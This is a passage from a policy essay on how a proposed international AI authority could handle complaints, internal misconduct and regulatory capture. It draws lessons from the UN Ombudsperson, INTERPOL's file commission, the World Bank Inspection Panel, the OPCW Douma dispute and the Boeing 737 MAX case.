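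The Ombudsperson cannot compel a government to share secrets. The office has 22 agreements or arrangements with governments for access to classified material, but some states ignore its questions, and others oppose a removal without saying why. Malanjum (2024), in *Letter dated 28 March 2024 from the Ombudsperson addressed to the President*, insisted that a petitioner must not suffer because governments stayed silent, and that their silence may mean no evidence exists. This is a useful rule for any reviewer who depends on foreign intelligence. Since 2021 petitioners have received a redacted copy of the Ombudsperson's report, but only after the committee has decided.

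Richard Malanjum, the Malaysian judge who wrote these reports as the fourth Ombudsperson, had much less security in that role than a judge has. Malanjum (2023) told the committee in *Remarks of Ombudsperson, Mr. Richard Malanjum, following Secretariat Briefing* that he worked as a consultant on successive contracts with no guarantee of renewal. The UN department that evaluated consultants like him also employed his two staff and had to approve his travel. He said nobody had tried to influence any of his cases. But his independence depended on the goodwill of current officials, and later officials might show less.

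The arrangement got worse as the UN ran short of cash. Malanjum had to cancel interviews with one petitioner and a character witness for lack of travel money, and the committee had to allow two extra months so that he could travel later. His own contract, which depended on budget approval, became less certain. In March 2025 he announced that he would leave that October, without giving a reason in his report. He had already warned in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson addressed to the President* (Malanjum, 2024) that nobody was in place to protect the staff's independence between one Ombudsperson and the next.

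The office has also attracted few applicants, accepting 112 petitions in about fifteen years. Malanjum suspected that many listed people did not know it existed. He proposed sending every new listing to the Ombudsperson automatically after a set period, but the Security Council did not adopt the idea when it renewed his mandate in 2024. That mandate runs only until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*, while the sanctions have no end date. An AI authority's complaints office should last as long as the powers it reviews, because otherwise a single veto could end the office and leave the restrictions in place.

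### INTERPOL's Commission for the Control of Files

INTERPOL connects the police forces of 196 countries and circulates "Red Notices", which are requests to find and arrest people wanted for extradition. Its constitution forbids it to take part in political matters, but governments have used its notices against exiled opponents. Anyone, including the target of a notice, can ask the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files what information INTERPOL holds about them and request that it be deleted. INTERPOL's General Assembly elects the Commission's seven members, and the Commission's decisions are binding on INTERPOL.

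Admissible requests rose from 975 in 2017 to 2,586 in 2024, according to Estlund Law's *Lyon, France*. The Commission is supposed to answer requests for access within four months and requests for deletion within nine, which may already be too late for someone detained abroad and awaiting extradition. In 2024 it missed these deadlines in 70 per cent of access cases and 30 per cent of deletion cases.

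McHenry and Kamara (2025) told INTERPOL's General Assembly that about 60 per cent of the deletion cases went against the police force that had supplied the data (*Speech by CCF Chairperson Teresa McHenry and Vice-Chairperson Mohamed Kamara*). That figure includes straightforward cases in which the police never answered the Commission's questions. In the harder cases that members decided in full session, 65 per cent of the data complied with INTERPOL's rules. The Commission closed 2,717 cases in 2024, more than it received, but a large backlog remained. INTERPOL has since given it more staff and money.

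The Commission decides only whether INTERPOL's handling of the data complies with its own rules. It cannot decide whether an applicant is guilty, whether the police forged the evidence or whether a country's courts are fair in general. A similar limit would make an AI complaints office nearly useless to a company whose only objection was that the authority had its facts wrong.

Another problem, according to ECBA, is that the Commission sends applicants a summary of the police force's answers only with its final decision, even when the police have no objection to applicants seeing them. Applicants therefore cannot correct a mistake before the decision, which leads to more requests to reopen cases. ECBA proposes showing applicants the answers and allowing 30 days for a reply. Information that really must stay secret is harder to handle. The Commission insists on seeing all of it, and has sometimes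 deleted data because a police force would neither answer its questions properly nor let the applicant see the material, which gives governments a reason to share more.

In November 2025 the General Assembly amended the Commission's statute. The most useful change gives INTERPOL's General Secretariat, its central staff, 45 days to tell the Commission whether it holds data on an applicant. In 2024 some of these replies took up to six months, according to Bromund, Magri and Grossman in *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute and Rules on the Processing of Data*. The amendments also weaken the Commission. If the Secretariat is checking the data itself, the Commission must now wait for it to finish, with no firm deadline. The Commission can normally order INTERPOL to block data temporarily, for example when an applicant is about to be extradited. Bromund and colleagues fear that the duty to wait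 could prevent this when it is most urgent.

The other change bars the Commission from reading police forces' direct messages unless it learns of a possible violation or a recipient gives permission. By 2021, police were sending more than 28 million such messages a year. A government that lost its Red Notice could therefore ask for the same arrest by message, and the Commission might never find out. The founders of an AI authority should expect similar evasion. If reviewers could examine formal refusals but not the messages between the Technical Body and the two governments on its Council, officials would have a reason to handle sensitive matters by message.

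### The World Bank Inspection Panel

The World Bank created its Inspection Panel in 1993, after an independent review found that the Bank had broken its own resettlement rules when it financed a large dam on India's Narmada river. Two or more people who share an interest can complain to the Panel that the Bank's failure to follow its policies has harmed them or is likely to. They need no contract with the Bank, and a local organisation can act for them. Neither the Ombudsperson nor INTERPOL's Commission lets a community complain about a general practice in this way.

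If the Bank's Board authorises an investigation, the Panel's three members can question staff and read the Bank's files. They serve a single five-year term and can never work for the Bank afterwards, so being lenient would not help them keep or get a job there. But they can only report what they find. Bank managers then propose a response, and the Board decides. The Panel cannot stop a project, award compensation or judge the borrowing government.

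Its reports have nevertheless had large effects. In 1999 a campaign group complained about a Chinese plan to move about 58,000 poor farmers onto land used by Tibetan and Mongol herders. The Panel found serious breaches of the Bank's rules, and several governments on the Board demanded further studies. In 2000 China withdrew its request for the money and said it would pay for the project itself, so the complaint kept the Bank out of the project but couldn't protect the herders from their government's plan.

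An AI authority could use a similar procedure for complaints about its general practices. Suppose inspectors routinely opened patients' records while checking hospital computers. Individual patients might never find out, but a patients' association could ask for an inquiry. A report and a public response would be a reasonable remedy, because the inspectors' methods need to change. They would not be enough for a company waiting for permission to start work, which needs a binding decision.

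### A medical company and a secret accusation

Suppose a Danish company wants to train a model to predict the side effects of new drugs. The run needs 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which 500 H100s could complete in about 23 days at 50 per cent utilisation. The MIRI draft allows a run of this size only with approval. The Technical Body refuses, citing "security information". An American agency has intercepted messages that seem to show one of the company's engineers offering its code to a banned research project, but another person with the same name wrote them.

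Under the draft, the company could only ask Denmark to raise the matter with the Council, on which Denmark has no seat. A complaints office should be open to both the company and the engineer, whose career the accusation could ruin. Because the engineer may never hear of the accusation, the charter could adapt Malanjum's proposal and automatically send the reviewers every refusal that relies on secret claims about a named person.

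Denmark might have a complaint of its own, for instance that inspectors had asked for records the treaty does not entitle them to. Under the IAEA's standard inspection agreement, either the state or the agency can take most disputes about the agreement's meaning to three arbitrators, whose decision binds both. The main exception is a finding by the agency's Board that it cannot verify that a state has not diverted nuclear material. An AI authority could likewise leave breach findings to its Council and let arbitrators settle other disputes.

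The company's case depends on the secret evidence. The reviewers and a "special advocate" should see all of it. The advocate is a lawyer with security clearance who argues for the company but may not tell it the secrets. British courts have used such lawyers in national security cases since the late 1990s. An advocate can do little for a client who doesn't know the accusation, and in 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that detained terrorism suspects must learn enough about the allegations to give their advocate effective instructions. The company might need only one sentence, such as "In March an engineer on this project offered code to outsiders." It could then show that the engineer was on parental leave that month and had no access to the code.

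If the American agency refused to let the reviewers see the messages at all, the authority should not be allowed to count them against the company. It could still treat them as a tip, send inspectors to look at the company's access records, and refuse permission if those records confirmed the story. Under this rule, the authority would sometimes approve a run despite a true warning that nobody could confirm. For a run below the draft's absolute limit, which inspectors would watch from start to finish, that risk seems acceptable.

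| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company complains about the refusal |
| 7 | The Technical Body gives the reviewers and the special advocate its whole file |
| 10 | The reviewers rule on temporary measures and send the company a summary of the accusation |
| 30 | The company and the special advocate reply |
| 60 | The reviewers decide |
| 74 | The decision takes effect unless two-thirds of the Council vote to block it and publish their reasons |

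This timetable is much faster than the UN's or INTERPOL's, so meeting it would take a larger staff. Like the Ombudsperson, the reviewers should decide on current facts, in this case those on day 60, so that a company with a real security problem could fix it and start work. If the Technical Body missed a deadline, the reviewers would decide without the papers it had failed to submit. INTERPOL's experience suggests that the office under review should never control the timing of the review.

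The remedy has to bind every official who can refuse approval. The MIRI draft also requires American and Chinese consent, so if a ruling bound only the Technical Body, either government could still block the company. The charter could make a national refusal lapse after 74 days unless the government had shown the reviewers good grounds for it. Great powers would dislike this, though they could still try to persuade the rest of the Council. On a council of two, both members would have to vote to block the decision.

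The company should also recover its losses. At $2 per chip-hour, 500 idle chips cost $24,000 a day, or nearly $1.8 million over 74 days. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the company could use the chips to run existing models. The authority would need a fund for such payments, so that the Council could not block an award by refusing to budget for it.

The reviewers would need better protection than Malanjum had. They could serve a single seven-year term with a guaranteed salary, choose their own staff and, like the World Bank's panel members, accept a ban on later employment with the organisation. If the Council alone appointed them, it would be choosing who reviews its own vetoes, so the other member states should elect at least half.

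### Could complaints stall urgent action?

The strongest worry about any such office is that a dangerous developer would use it to gain time. A very large data centre could pass the MIRI draft's training limit within hours, long before anyone could hold a hearing. A hostile government could also have its companies file hundreds of complaints to keep the authority's experts busy writing replies.

Most of this danger disappears if restrictions stay in force during the review. UN sanctions already work this way, with a petitioner's assets staying frozen until the name comes off the list. The authority could order a pause first and defend it afterwards, and a developer would benefit from complaining only if it won. Delay would hurt the complainant instead. That is unfair to complainants who have done nothing wrong, which is why the deadlines and the compensation matter.

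Some measures cannot be undone, such as destroying chips, deleting a model or publishing a company's name. The reviewers should be able to suspend these for a few weeks, as long as the dangerous equipment stays switched off. Sealed chips cannot be used for training, so the authority loses very little by waiting to destroy them. In the Danish case, a temporary order might let the company prepare its data or train a much smaller test model under supervision, but not start the disputed run.

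A flood of complaints would be harder to manage. The reviewers could hear similar cases together and dismiss abusive ones quickly. INTERPOL's Commission gained a similar power in 2025, but Bromund and colleagues object that its wording does not separate abusive requests from unfounded ones. They had recommended that the Commission give a reasoned decision even when it suspects abuse. A short written reason would take an hour or two and make it harder to dismiss an inconvenient complaint as abusive.

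Review also gives more people access to secrets. In January 2026 the BBC and Disclose, a French investigative outlet, reported on a leak from INTERPOL. If leaked, complainants' files could be as damaging as an inspector's. Reviewers could be limited to reading intelligence in a guarded room, with a record of who opened each file. A small risk of leaks would remain, and some agencies would share less because of it.

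Finally, the reviewers might mistakenly approve a dangerous training run. The Technical Body could still pause the training, so it should be able to correct a mistake below the limit. Above the limit, a mistake could be much worse, and judges have no special skill in predicting what a new model will do. For those runs, the charter could let judges strike down a refusal based on false facts or bad faith, but leave the new decision to the Technical Body.

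## Who investigates misconduct inside the authority?

The reviewers in the Danish company's case could overturn a refusal, but they would not find out whether somebody had bribed an official to issue it. Investigators inside the authority would have to do that. They might also have to investigate an inspector for selling trade secrets, or their own boss, the Director-General, for suppressing an awkward finding.

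### How the UN investigates itself

The UN General Assembly created the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) in 1994. Its staff audit the UN's spending and investigate suspected fraud, theft and sexual abuse, then report to managers, who decide on any punishment. An Ethics Office advises employees and hears complaints of retaliation for reporting misconduct. An audit committee of five outside experts reviews OIOS's plans and budget. Employees who dispute a decision about their jobs can go to the UN Dispute Tribunal, and the losing side can appeal. The United Nations Appeals Tribunal (2025), for example, dismissed an appeal by an investment officer at the UN pension fund in a case about passing confidential information to the media.

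The OPCW has its own Office of Internal Oversight, and its employees take their disputes to the ILO tribunal that heard Bustani's case.

The head of OIOS has strong formal protections. The Secretary-General chooses the head for a single five-year term, but the General Assembly must approve both the choice and any dismissal. Even so, when the Swedish auditor Inga-Britt Ahlenius left the post in 2010, she wrote a long memo accusing then Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon of undermining the office's independence. Ban's staff had blocked her choice of a former American prosecutor to run investigations. They replied that she had broken the rules by putting no women on the final list. Whoever was right, officials whom the office might have to investigate were able to block its choice of chief investigator.

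An oversight office is also less independent when the managers it audits control its funding. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that managers of UN funds and programmes could refuse an audit by the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), or refuse to pay for one.

Other UN bodies often give their investigators less protection. *Review of Whistle-blower Policies and Practices in United Nations System Organizations* (Cronin and Afifi, 2018) examined 28 of them for the Joint Inspection Unit. Devex's *UN's lack of protection for whistleblowers* describes the unit as the UN's only external oversight body able to conduct investigations. The review found that more than half of the heads of oversight had no term limit, so they might have to please the organisation's leaders to keep their jobs. At the International Maritime Organization, one person ran both oversight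 and ethics, and an employee with a complaint about the investigators would have had to take it to the investigators' own chief.

### What a whistleblower has to show

The UN's central rules, revised in 2017, protect employees who report misconduct in good faith and with some evidence, or who cooperate with an audit or investigation. Employees must normally report misconduct inside the organisation. An employee who goes to a newspaper or a government keeps this protection only in narrow circumstances, such as when the matter is serious and the UN has not answered for six months.

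Suppose an auditor reports her director for fraud and loses her job two months later. She complains to the Ethics Office, which decides whether there is a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence for a reasonable belief that the director retaliated. If there is, investigators take over and the burden of proof moves to the organisation, which must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have ended her contract anyway. The head of the organisation then makes the final decision, and can give the auditor her job back, move her to another department or discipline the director.

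Cronin and Afifi found this reversed burden of proof in 17 of the 23 policies they reviewed, but some organisations ignored it in practice. Many also gave complainants no outside appeal if the ethics office rejected their case at the start.

An employee who takes a claim of abuse of authority to the ILO tribunal has to prove the improper motive herself. In *Proving abuse of authority*, Bajer-Pellet and Villaz (2026) counted almost twenty judgments on such claims since 2023, only three of them in the employee's favour. In one of the three, the judges criticised internal investigators at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization for examining each incident separately and ignoring their combined effect, and awarded the employee €60,000 in moral damages. Such awards are usually no more than €10,000.

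### How many complaints succeed

Between 2012 and 2016, employees of 18 UN organisations made 278 formal complaints of retaliation. Sixty-two passed the prima facie stage, and investigators confirmed retaliation in 20, or about 7 per cent of all complaints.

Cronin and Afifi also found that the ILO tribunal had ruled for the employee in 66 per cent of cases related to retaliation, all of them from organisations with no independent appeal at the prima facie stage. This suggests that internal offices were turning away good complaints, even though people who persist as far as a tribunal probably have better cases than most. The low success rate might still mean that most of the complaints were weak.

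Many victims of retaliation never made a formal complaint. In the Joint Inspection Unit's staff survey, 12.8 per cent of those who had reported misconduct or helped with an oversight inquiry said they had faced retaliation. Oversight offices received 10,413 reports of misconduct over the same five years. If the survey's rate applied to all these reports, there were about 1,300 cases of retaliation, nearly five times the number of formal complaints. The comparison is rough, since people with grievances may have been more likely to answer the survey.

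Even a successful complaint may bring little. Francesco Zambon, an official of the World Health Organization (WHO) in Venice, coordinated a report on Italy's response to Covid-19, which WHO withdrew a day after publishing it in May 2020. Zambon said a WHO assistant director-general had pressed him to change a passage about Italy's outdated pandemic plan. He resigned in 2021 and took WHO to the ILO tribunal. In 2025 the judges awarded him 15,000 Swiss francs because WHO should have publicly distanced itself from remarks the assistant director-general had made about him. The judges did not call WHO's conduct retaliation, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon*, in which several campaign groups criticised the ruling.

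A US law meant to force improvements withholds 15 per cent of American contributions from any international organisation that the Secretary of State has not certified as following best practice on whistleblowers. By 2017 the government had applied it only once, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Should Enforce the Law to Improve U.N. Whistle-blower Protections* (2017).

### The dispute over Douma

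An inspector who disagrees with a report's conclusions has even less protection, because the disagreement may not involve any misconduct. Nearly a quarter of the personnel cases that Cronin and Afifi studied were, or began as, disagreements about policy or procedure. The employee suffered severe retaliation in every one of these cases, and most of the disputes eventually reached governments or the press.

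The OPCW had a dispute of this kind over Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus where more than 40 people died on 7 April 2018. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and fired missiles at Syria a week later. In March 2019 the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, whose job did not include assigning blame, found reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a chemical weapon, probably chlorine.

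Two inspectors objected. One of them, the chemist Brendan Whelan, had written most of the mission's first draft. According to Maté (2026), a journalist at The Grayzone, which has campaigned for the dissenters, Whelan and two colleagues consulted German military toxicologists in June 2018. The toxicologists said that the victims' rapid collapse and foaming at the mouth did not fit chlorine, and a senior OPCW scientist recorded that they had raised the possibility of a staged attack. The final report mentioned neither the consultation nor the toxicologists' opinion. Whelan (2026) insists that he was protesting the handling of the evidence, not claiming to know whether an attack had happened.

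The other inspector, Ian Henderson, studied two gas cylinders found in Douma. He concluded that somebody had more likely placed them by hand than dropped them from the air, which would mean that rebels had faked the attack. His paper appeared on an activist website in May 2019.

The OPCW answered that both men had seen only part of the evidence. Its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) says that Henderson did not belong to the mission, and that the mission had asked three independent experts on mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy about the cylinders. Whelan left the OPCW in August 2018, before the mission did most of its analysis, and had agreed in writing to the interim report published that July. According to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026), which is highly critical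 of the dissenters, Whelan's own draft listed a non-chemical incident as only one possibility and did not rule out a chemical attack.

After interviewing 29 people, the investigators concluded that both men had deliberately broken confidentiality rules. They found that Henderson had ignored an order not to contact outsiders, misled at least two university professors into thinking that the OPCW had hired them, and given them a USB drive containing highly protected files. The case against Whelan was mainly that he had discussed secret material with former colleagues who had no need to know it. The investigators did not find enough evidence that either man had sent the paper to the website. Neither gave evidence, although Whelan had offered to review the draft findings on conditions that the OPCW rejected.

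The OPCW put Director-General Fernando Arias's deputy in charge of the inquiry, with two external investigators to help (OPCW, 2020). She was therefore judging two men who had attacked a report that her boss was defending. Arias told member states that the men "are not whistleblowers" and that their conclusions were wrong.

Whelan challenged his punishment, which included a lifetime ban from working at the OPCW, at the ILO tribunal. As Almassian describes in *Whistleblower Vindicated*, the judges set it aside in late 2025 because the OPCW had not properly told him the charges before punishing him. They awarded him €20,000, plus €2,000 in costs, but did not rule on what had happened in Douma. In its defence, the OPCW had told the tribunal that the toxicologists' information "was not included in the Final Report". Maté calls this an admission of censorship. The statement confirms that the mission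 omitted the toxicologists' opinion, but does not give a reason.

By then the OPCW had investigated Douma again. In January 2023 its Investigation and Identification Team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders. The team tested several theories of a staged attack and could not substantiate them, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. The team also consulted another toxicologist, who thought the symptoms were broadly consistent with very high concentrations of chlorine. Maté objects that this expert assessed only accounts from selected witnesses and did not address the foaming visible in videos of the dead.

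That objection deserves an answer, but it leaves the staging theory with little support. A chlorine attack by the Syrian air force is by far the best explanation of the evidence. The OPCW still handled the disagreement badly. The mission could have described the German opinion in a page of its 2019 report and explained why it reached a different conclusion. Al-Bab (2019) reported Arias as saying that the organisation considers all views, but readers could not check whether the mission had considered this one.

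The Douma mission had good reason for secrecy, because witnesses were in danger and in April 2018 Dutch authorities had caught Russian agents trying to hack the OPCW's wifi. But the mission could have reported what the toxicologists thought without naming them, and its failure to do so became the dissenters' best argument when the leaks began.

### Whom Article X of the MIRI draft protects

Article X of the MIRI draft gives broad protection to people who expose secret AI projects. It covers contractors, suppliers and relatives as well as employees, whereas fewer than half of the UN policies protected people without staff contracts. It cancels any secrecy agreement that would prevent a protected report, and it requires members to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe travel. Scher and colleagues wanted to fill a gap in nuclear inspection, where nothing in the Non-Proliferation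 Treaty or the IAEA's rules protects informants from government retaliation.

The article protects good-faith reports of violations of the agreement, or of other activities that seriously risk human extinction. This definition fits a hidden data centre well, but it fits misconduct by the Technical Body's own staff much less well:

| What a Technical Body employee reports | Does Article X cover it? |
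|---|---|
| The Director-General has hidden evidence of a secret training run | Yes, because the run itself violates the agreement |
| A colleague has revealed a whistleblower's name | Yes, expressly |
| An inspector has sold a company's trade secrets | Unclear |
| A team has ignored evidence that clears an accused state | Apparently not |
| A manager has taken bribes from a catering firm | No |

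Inspectors would therefore be protected if they thought the authority had missed a violation, but might not be if they thought it had accused an innocent state. Whelan's complaint was closer to the second kind. This difference could bias staff towards finding states guilty, and under Article XII a mistaken accusation could help justify an air strike.

Employees of the Technical Body would have weak protection even when Article X covers their reports. The article requires member states to prevent retaliation, but it does not expressly forbid the Technical Body from dismissing employees who criticize it. It also does not specify who must prove retaliation or what compensation a victim receives. An employee who wanted to accuse the Director-General would have to use a channel run by the Director-General's staff or go to a government. If an American inspector reported a Chinese colleague to the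 US government, China would reasonably suspect spying.

The treaty in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has almost the same clause, with the same gaps.

### An inspector general and a right to dissent

The founders could close most of these gaps by creating an inspector general whom the Director-General could neither appoint nor dismiss. An outside audit committee would propose candidates, and all the member states would elect one for a single seven-year term. The inspector general could be dismissed only if independent judges found that they had committed grave misconduct. The charter itself would have to create the office, because the Director-General could disband an ordinary division of the Technical Body.

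Giving the inspector general's office a fixed share of the authority's budget would stop managers from underfunding it. Two per cent of a budget the size of the OPCW's would be about €1.7 million a year, enough for perhaps ten investigators. The audit committee would hire outsiders to investigate any complaint about the inspector general.

Employees would send reports directly to the inspector general's office. The charter would exempt the office's files from the duty to share everything with the United States and China. Both governments would worry that the office might withhold evidence of a secret AI project. To address that concern, the inspector general could give them any such evidence within 48 hours, without naming the informant.

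If an employee complained that a dismissal was retaliation, the inspector general could suspend it until investigators had finished, and the authority would have to prove that it had other reasons for the dismissal. An outside tribunal should apply the same burden of proof on appeal. The inspector general should have no power to stop inspections, because anyone could make a false accusation to get one cancelled. The inspector general could investigate American and Chinese inspectors and bar them from sites, but only their own governments, which employ them, could prosecute or dismiss them.

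A right to dissent would deal with disagreements about evidence. Any inspector who had worked on a technical report could attach a note of up to two pages, anonymously if necessary, and the team leader would have to reply. The note and the reply would go to the Council and, with secrets removed, to the public. American intelligence agencies already do something similar. Their October 2002 assessment of Iraq's weapons recorded the State Department's doubts, but the version published that month did not name the agencies that disagreed, so the public was less likely to notice the dispute.

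Governments would certainly exploit inspectors' dissenting notes. Russia would have quoted one by Whelan in every debate about Douma, and a state under investigation might press an inspector from a friendly country to write one. Allowing notes only from people who had seen the evidence would prevent some of this, and a good reply from the authority would make a weak note less useful to governments. Russia used the leaked papers anyway, and those had no OPCW reply printed beside them. The notes need not slow the authority down, since an order to pause a training run could take effect at once and inspectors could add their objections within a week.

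## Could the AI industry capture its inspectors?

An inspector general could catch an official who took bribes, but companies can also win over inspectors who have broken no rule. "Capture" means steering a regulator towards the interests of the industry it should oversee. Governments can also capture a regulator, through votes, money and staff. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to gain control of their regulators, because a few firms with a great deal at stake will spend more on influence than millions of consumers who each lose a little. AI meets all three conditions that, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), increase the danger of capture: the technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

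### Influence without bribes

Inspectors would depend on companies for expertise, tools and data. If some of a data centre's chip-hours were unaccounted for, the engineers who ran the centre would be best able to explain the gap. Many privacy-preserving tests would rely on security features that NVIDIA designs, so the authority might have to ask NVIDIA how serious a flaw in those features was.

Companies can also offer inspectors jobs. An inspector who hopes to work for OpenAI has a reason not to annoy it. An inspector who used to be an engineer there may trust old colleagues too readily, although she will also know where they could hide something.

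Capture through shared assumptions is harder to notice. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, describe what the legal scholar James Kwak calls "cultural capture", in which regulators absorb an industry's worldview until they sincerely believe that helping the industry serves the public. Inspectors who had trained at AI companies might regard a certain level of risk as normal because everyone they knew did. Hiring from universities would not fully solve this, since many academic AI researchers rely on companies for money and computing power.

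An industry may want stricter rules, to keep competitors out, or weaker ones, to save money. Moss and Carpenter think industries now probably want weaker rules more often. Other groups have interests too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a centralised AI regulator, names teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies among those whose income AI threatens. They might want a halt to continue after it was safe to end. But private auditors could also be captured, because they too would need the industry's expertise and would usually depend on the companies for their fees.

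### Telling capture from cooperation

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people diagnose capture too easily. They define it as the repeated direction of regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". To prove it, an accuser has to:

1. give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
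2. show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
3. show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, predicted in a letter to a railway president that the new US railway commission would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have often quoted this as evidence that the railways captured the commission, but a prediction doesn't show that capture happened.

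For the first requirement, Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one could use the aims written into a regulator's founding laws. An AI authority's treaty could serve the same purpose. The other two requirements call for records that most regulators do not keep:

| Observation | Innocent explanation | What would point to capture |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors accept a company's account of some missing chip-hours | It fits the power records | They stopped checking after the company complained to their chief |
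| An inspector takes a job at an AI company | Her contract ended | Her rulings became more lenient once they began discussing the job |
| The authority approves nearly all of a company's requests | The company submits only safe ones | Its former employees approve more of them than other reviewers do, when a lottery assigns the cases |

Even the lottery would not settle the matter alone, because former employees might approve more requests simply by understanding them better.

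Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. In a simplified version of their formula, a regulation brings benefits *B* at a cost *K*, and capture causes a loss *C*. If *B* − *K* − *C* is still positive, the capture is weak, and the regulator needs repair. If it is negative, the capture is strong, and the public would be better off abolishing or replacing the regulator. They suspect that strong capture is rare.

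Even limited industry influence is more worrying in an AI authority than in most regulators. A captured food inspectorate does harm gradually, and people can notice and correct it. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, a single wrongly approved training run could undo everything the authority had achieved, even if companies had influenced very few of its decisions.

### Inspectors' pay and the seven-year limit

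Andersson Sundén and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They cite no source for these figures, but even if the engineers earned only $250,000, half the lower estimate, a company could almost double the best-paid inspector's salary. They also point out that arms control has usually recruited from fields that, unlike AI, have few private employers.

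Paying 100 specialists $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, roughly half the OPCW's budget. That is a lot for an international organisation, but renting 100,000 H100 chips for ten days costs about the same. Some good specialists would accept less. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on public salaries.

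The OPCW limits most professional staff to seven years' service, which stops them from becoming entrenched or spending a whole career inspecting the same chemical companies. But the limit forces out experienced people and makes every inspector think about the next job. If all of its roughly 100 inspectors stayed for the full seven years, about 14 would leave each year, and the average inspector would have served for three and a half years.

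The OPCW's members have been loosening its seven-year limit on staff service for years. A 2019 decision allows the organisation to rehire former inspectors, and an OPCW vacancy notice offers them two-year contracts if they have at least six years' experience and have taken a break first. In 2023 members acknowledged that the limit might keep staff from doing their work as well as possible, according to an OPCW decision. In March 2025 the Executive Council reaffirmed the limit but allowed more rehiring in exceptional cases, according to another decision.

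An AI authority could instead let specialists stay and move them to a different company every two years. They would have less time to grow close to the people they inspected, and the authority would keep their skills. After each move, they would need some months to learn the new company's systems. Departing AI inspectors would also pose a danger that the OPCW rarely faces to the same degree, because they would know several rival companies' training methods.

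### Boeing and the 737 MAX

A regulator that cannot hire enough experts may let companies check themselves. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated much of its certification work to aircraft makers. About 1,500 Boeing employees had authority to approve work on the FAA's behalf, while an FAA office of around 45 people oversaw them.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not know this when they decided what pilots needed to learn. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

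In September 2020 the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee blamed grossly insufficient FAA oversight, which they attributed to regulatory capture. They cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the responding employees with delegated authority said they had felt undue pressure. They also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

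Those cases come close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard, since the company asked for a decision and the regulator's managers gave in against expert advice. The software is a weaker example of capture, because Boeing could not have won officials over on a change they did not know about. In a 2021 settlement, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. The FAA's dependence on Boeing did make the deception easier.

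Congress kept the delegation system but required the FAA to approve each company employee who works in it. The MIRI draft's on-site approvals avoid delegation as long as the authority has enough inspectors. If it ran short of engineers, it would be tempted to let companies certify their own code.

### Companies in national delegations

Shipping companies have gained access to an international regulator through its member states. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency, sets rules for ships, and each government chooses its own delegates. In 2017 InfluenceMap, a research group that tracks lobbying, found that 31 per cent of the countries at a recent meeting of the IMO's environment committee had business representatives in their delegations. A company in Virginia runs the Marshall Islands' shipping register, and its staff have sat in the country's delegation. Transparency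 International, an anti-corruption group, reported in 2018 that delegates did not have to follow conflict-of-interest rules.

These figures show that companies had access to the IMO, but not that they controlled its decisions. In October 2025, IMO members postponed for a year a decision on charging ships for their emissions. The main shipping trade association had supported the plan, and the United States had threatened governments that voted for it. Someone who only counted company delegates would have misjudged where the pressure came from.

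A larger council would have other advantages over the MIRI draft's two-member Council, but it would give companies more national delegations through which to gain influence. A small country whose economy depended on one company's data centres might let that company write its delegates' instructions. The charter could bar employees and contractors of monitored companies from representing a state, and require all delegates to declare their financial interests. Small states would then have to train or borrow other experts.

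### The AI industry and its overseers so far

People already move between AI companies and the public bodies that test their models. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of its American counterpart, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the UK institute, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. These moves don't show that anyone made a biased decision, and the institutes would have struggled to test advanced models without people who knew how to build them.

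Research on the industry's influence relies heavily on expert opinion. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on proposed rules, cites interviews with 17 AI policy experts that Kevin Wei and colleagues published in 2024. Fifteen experts mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy and 10 mentioned influence over academics. The experts worried most about weak, absent or lopsided regulation. The interviews describe how companies may exert influence but don't measure how much they have changed any particular policy.

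The clearest recent case to examine is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a voluntary agreement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the agreement has no announced means of enforcement. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that company leaders had drafted the principles (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

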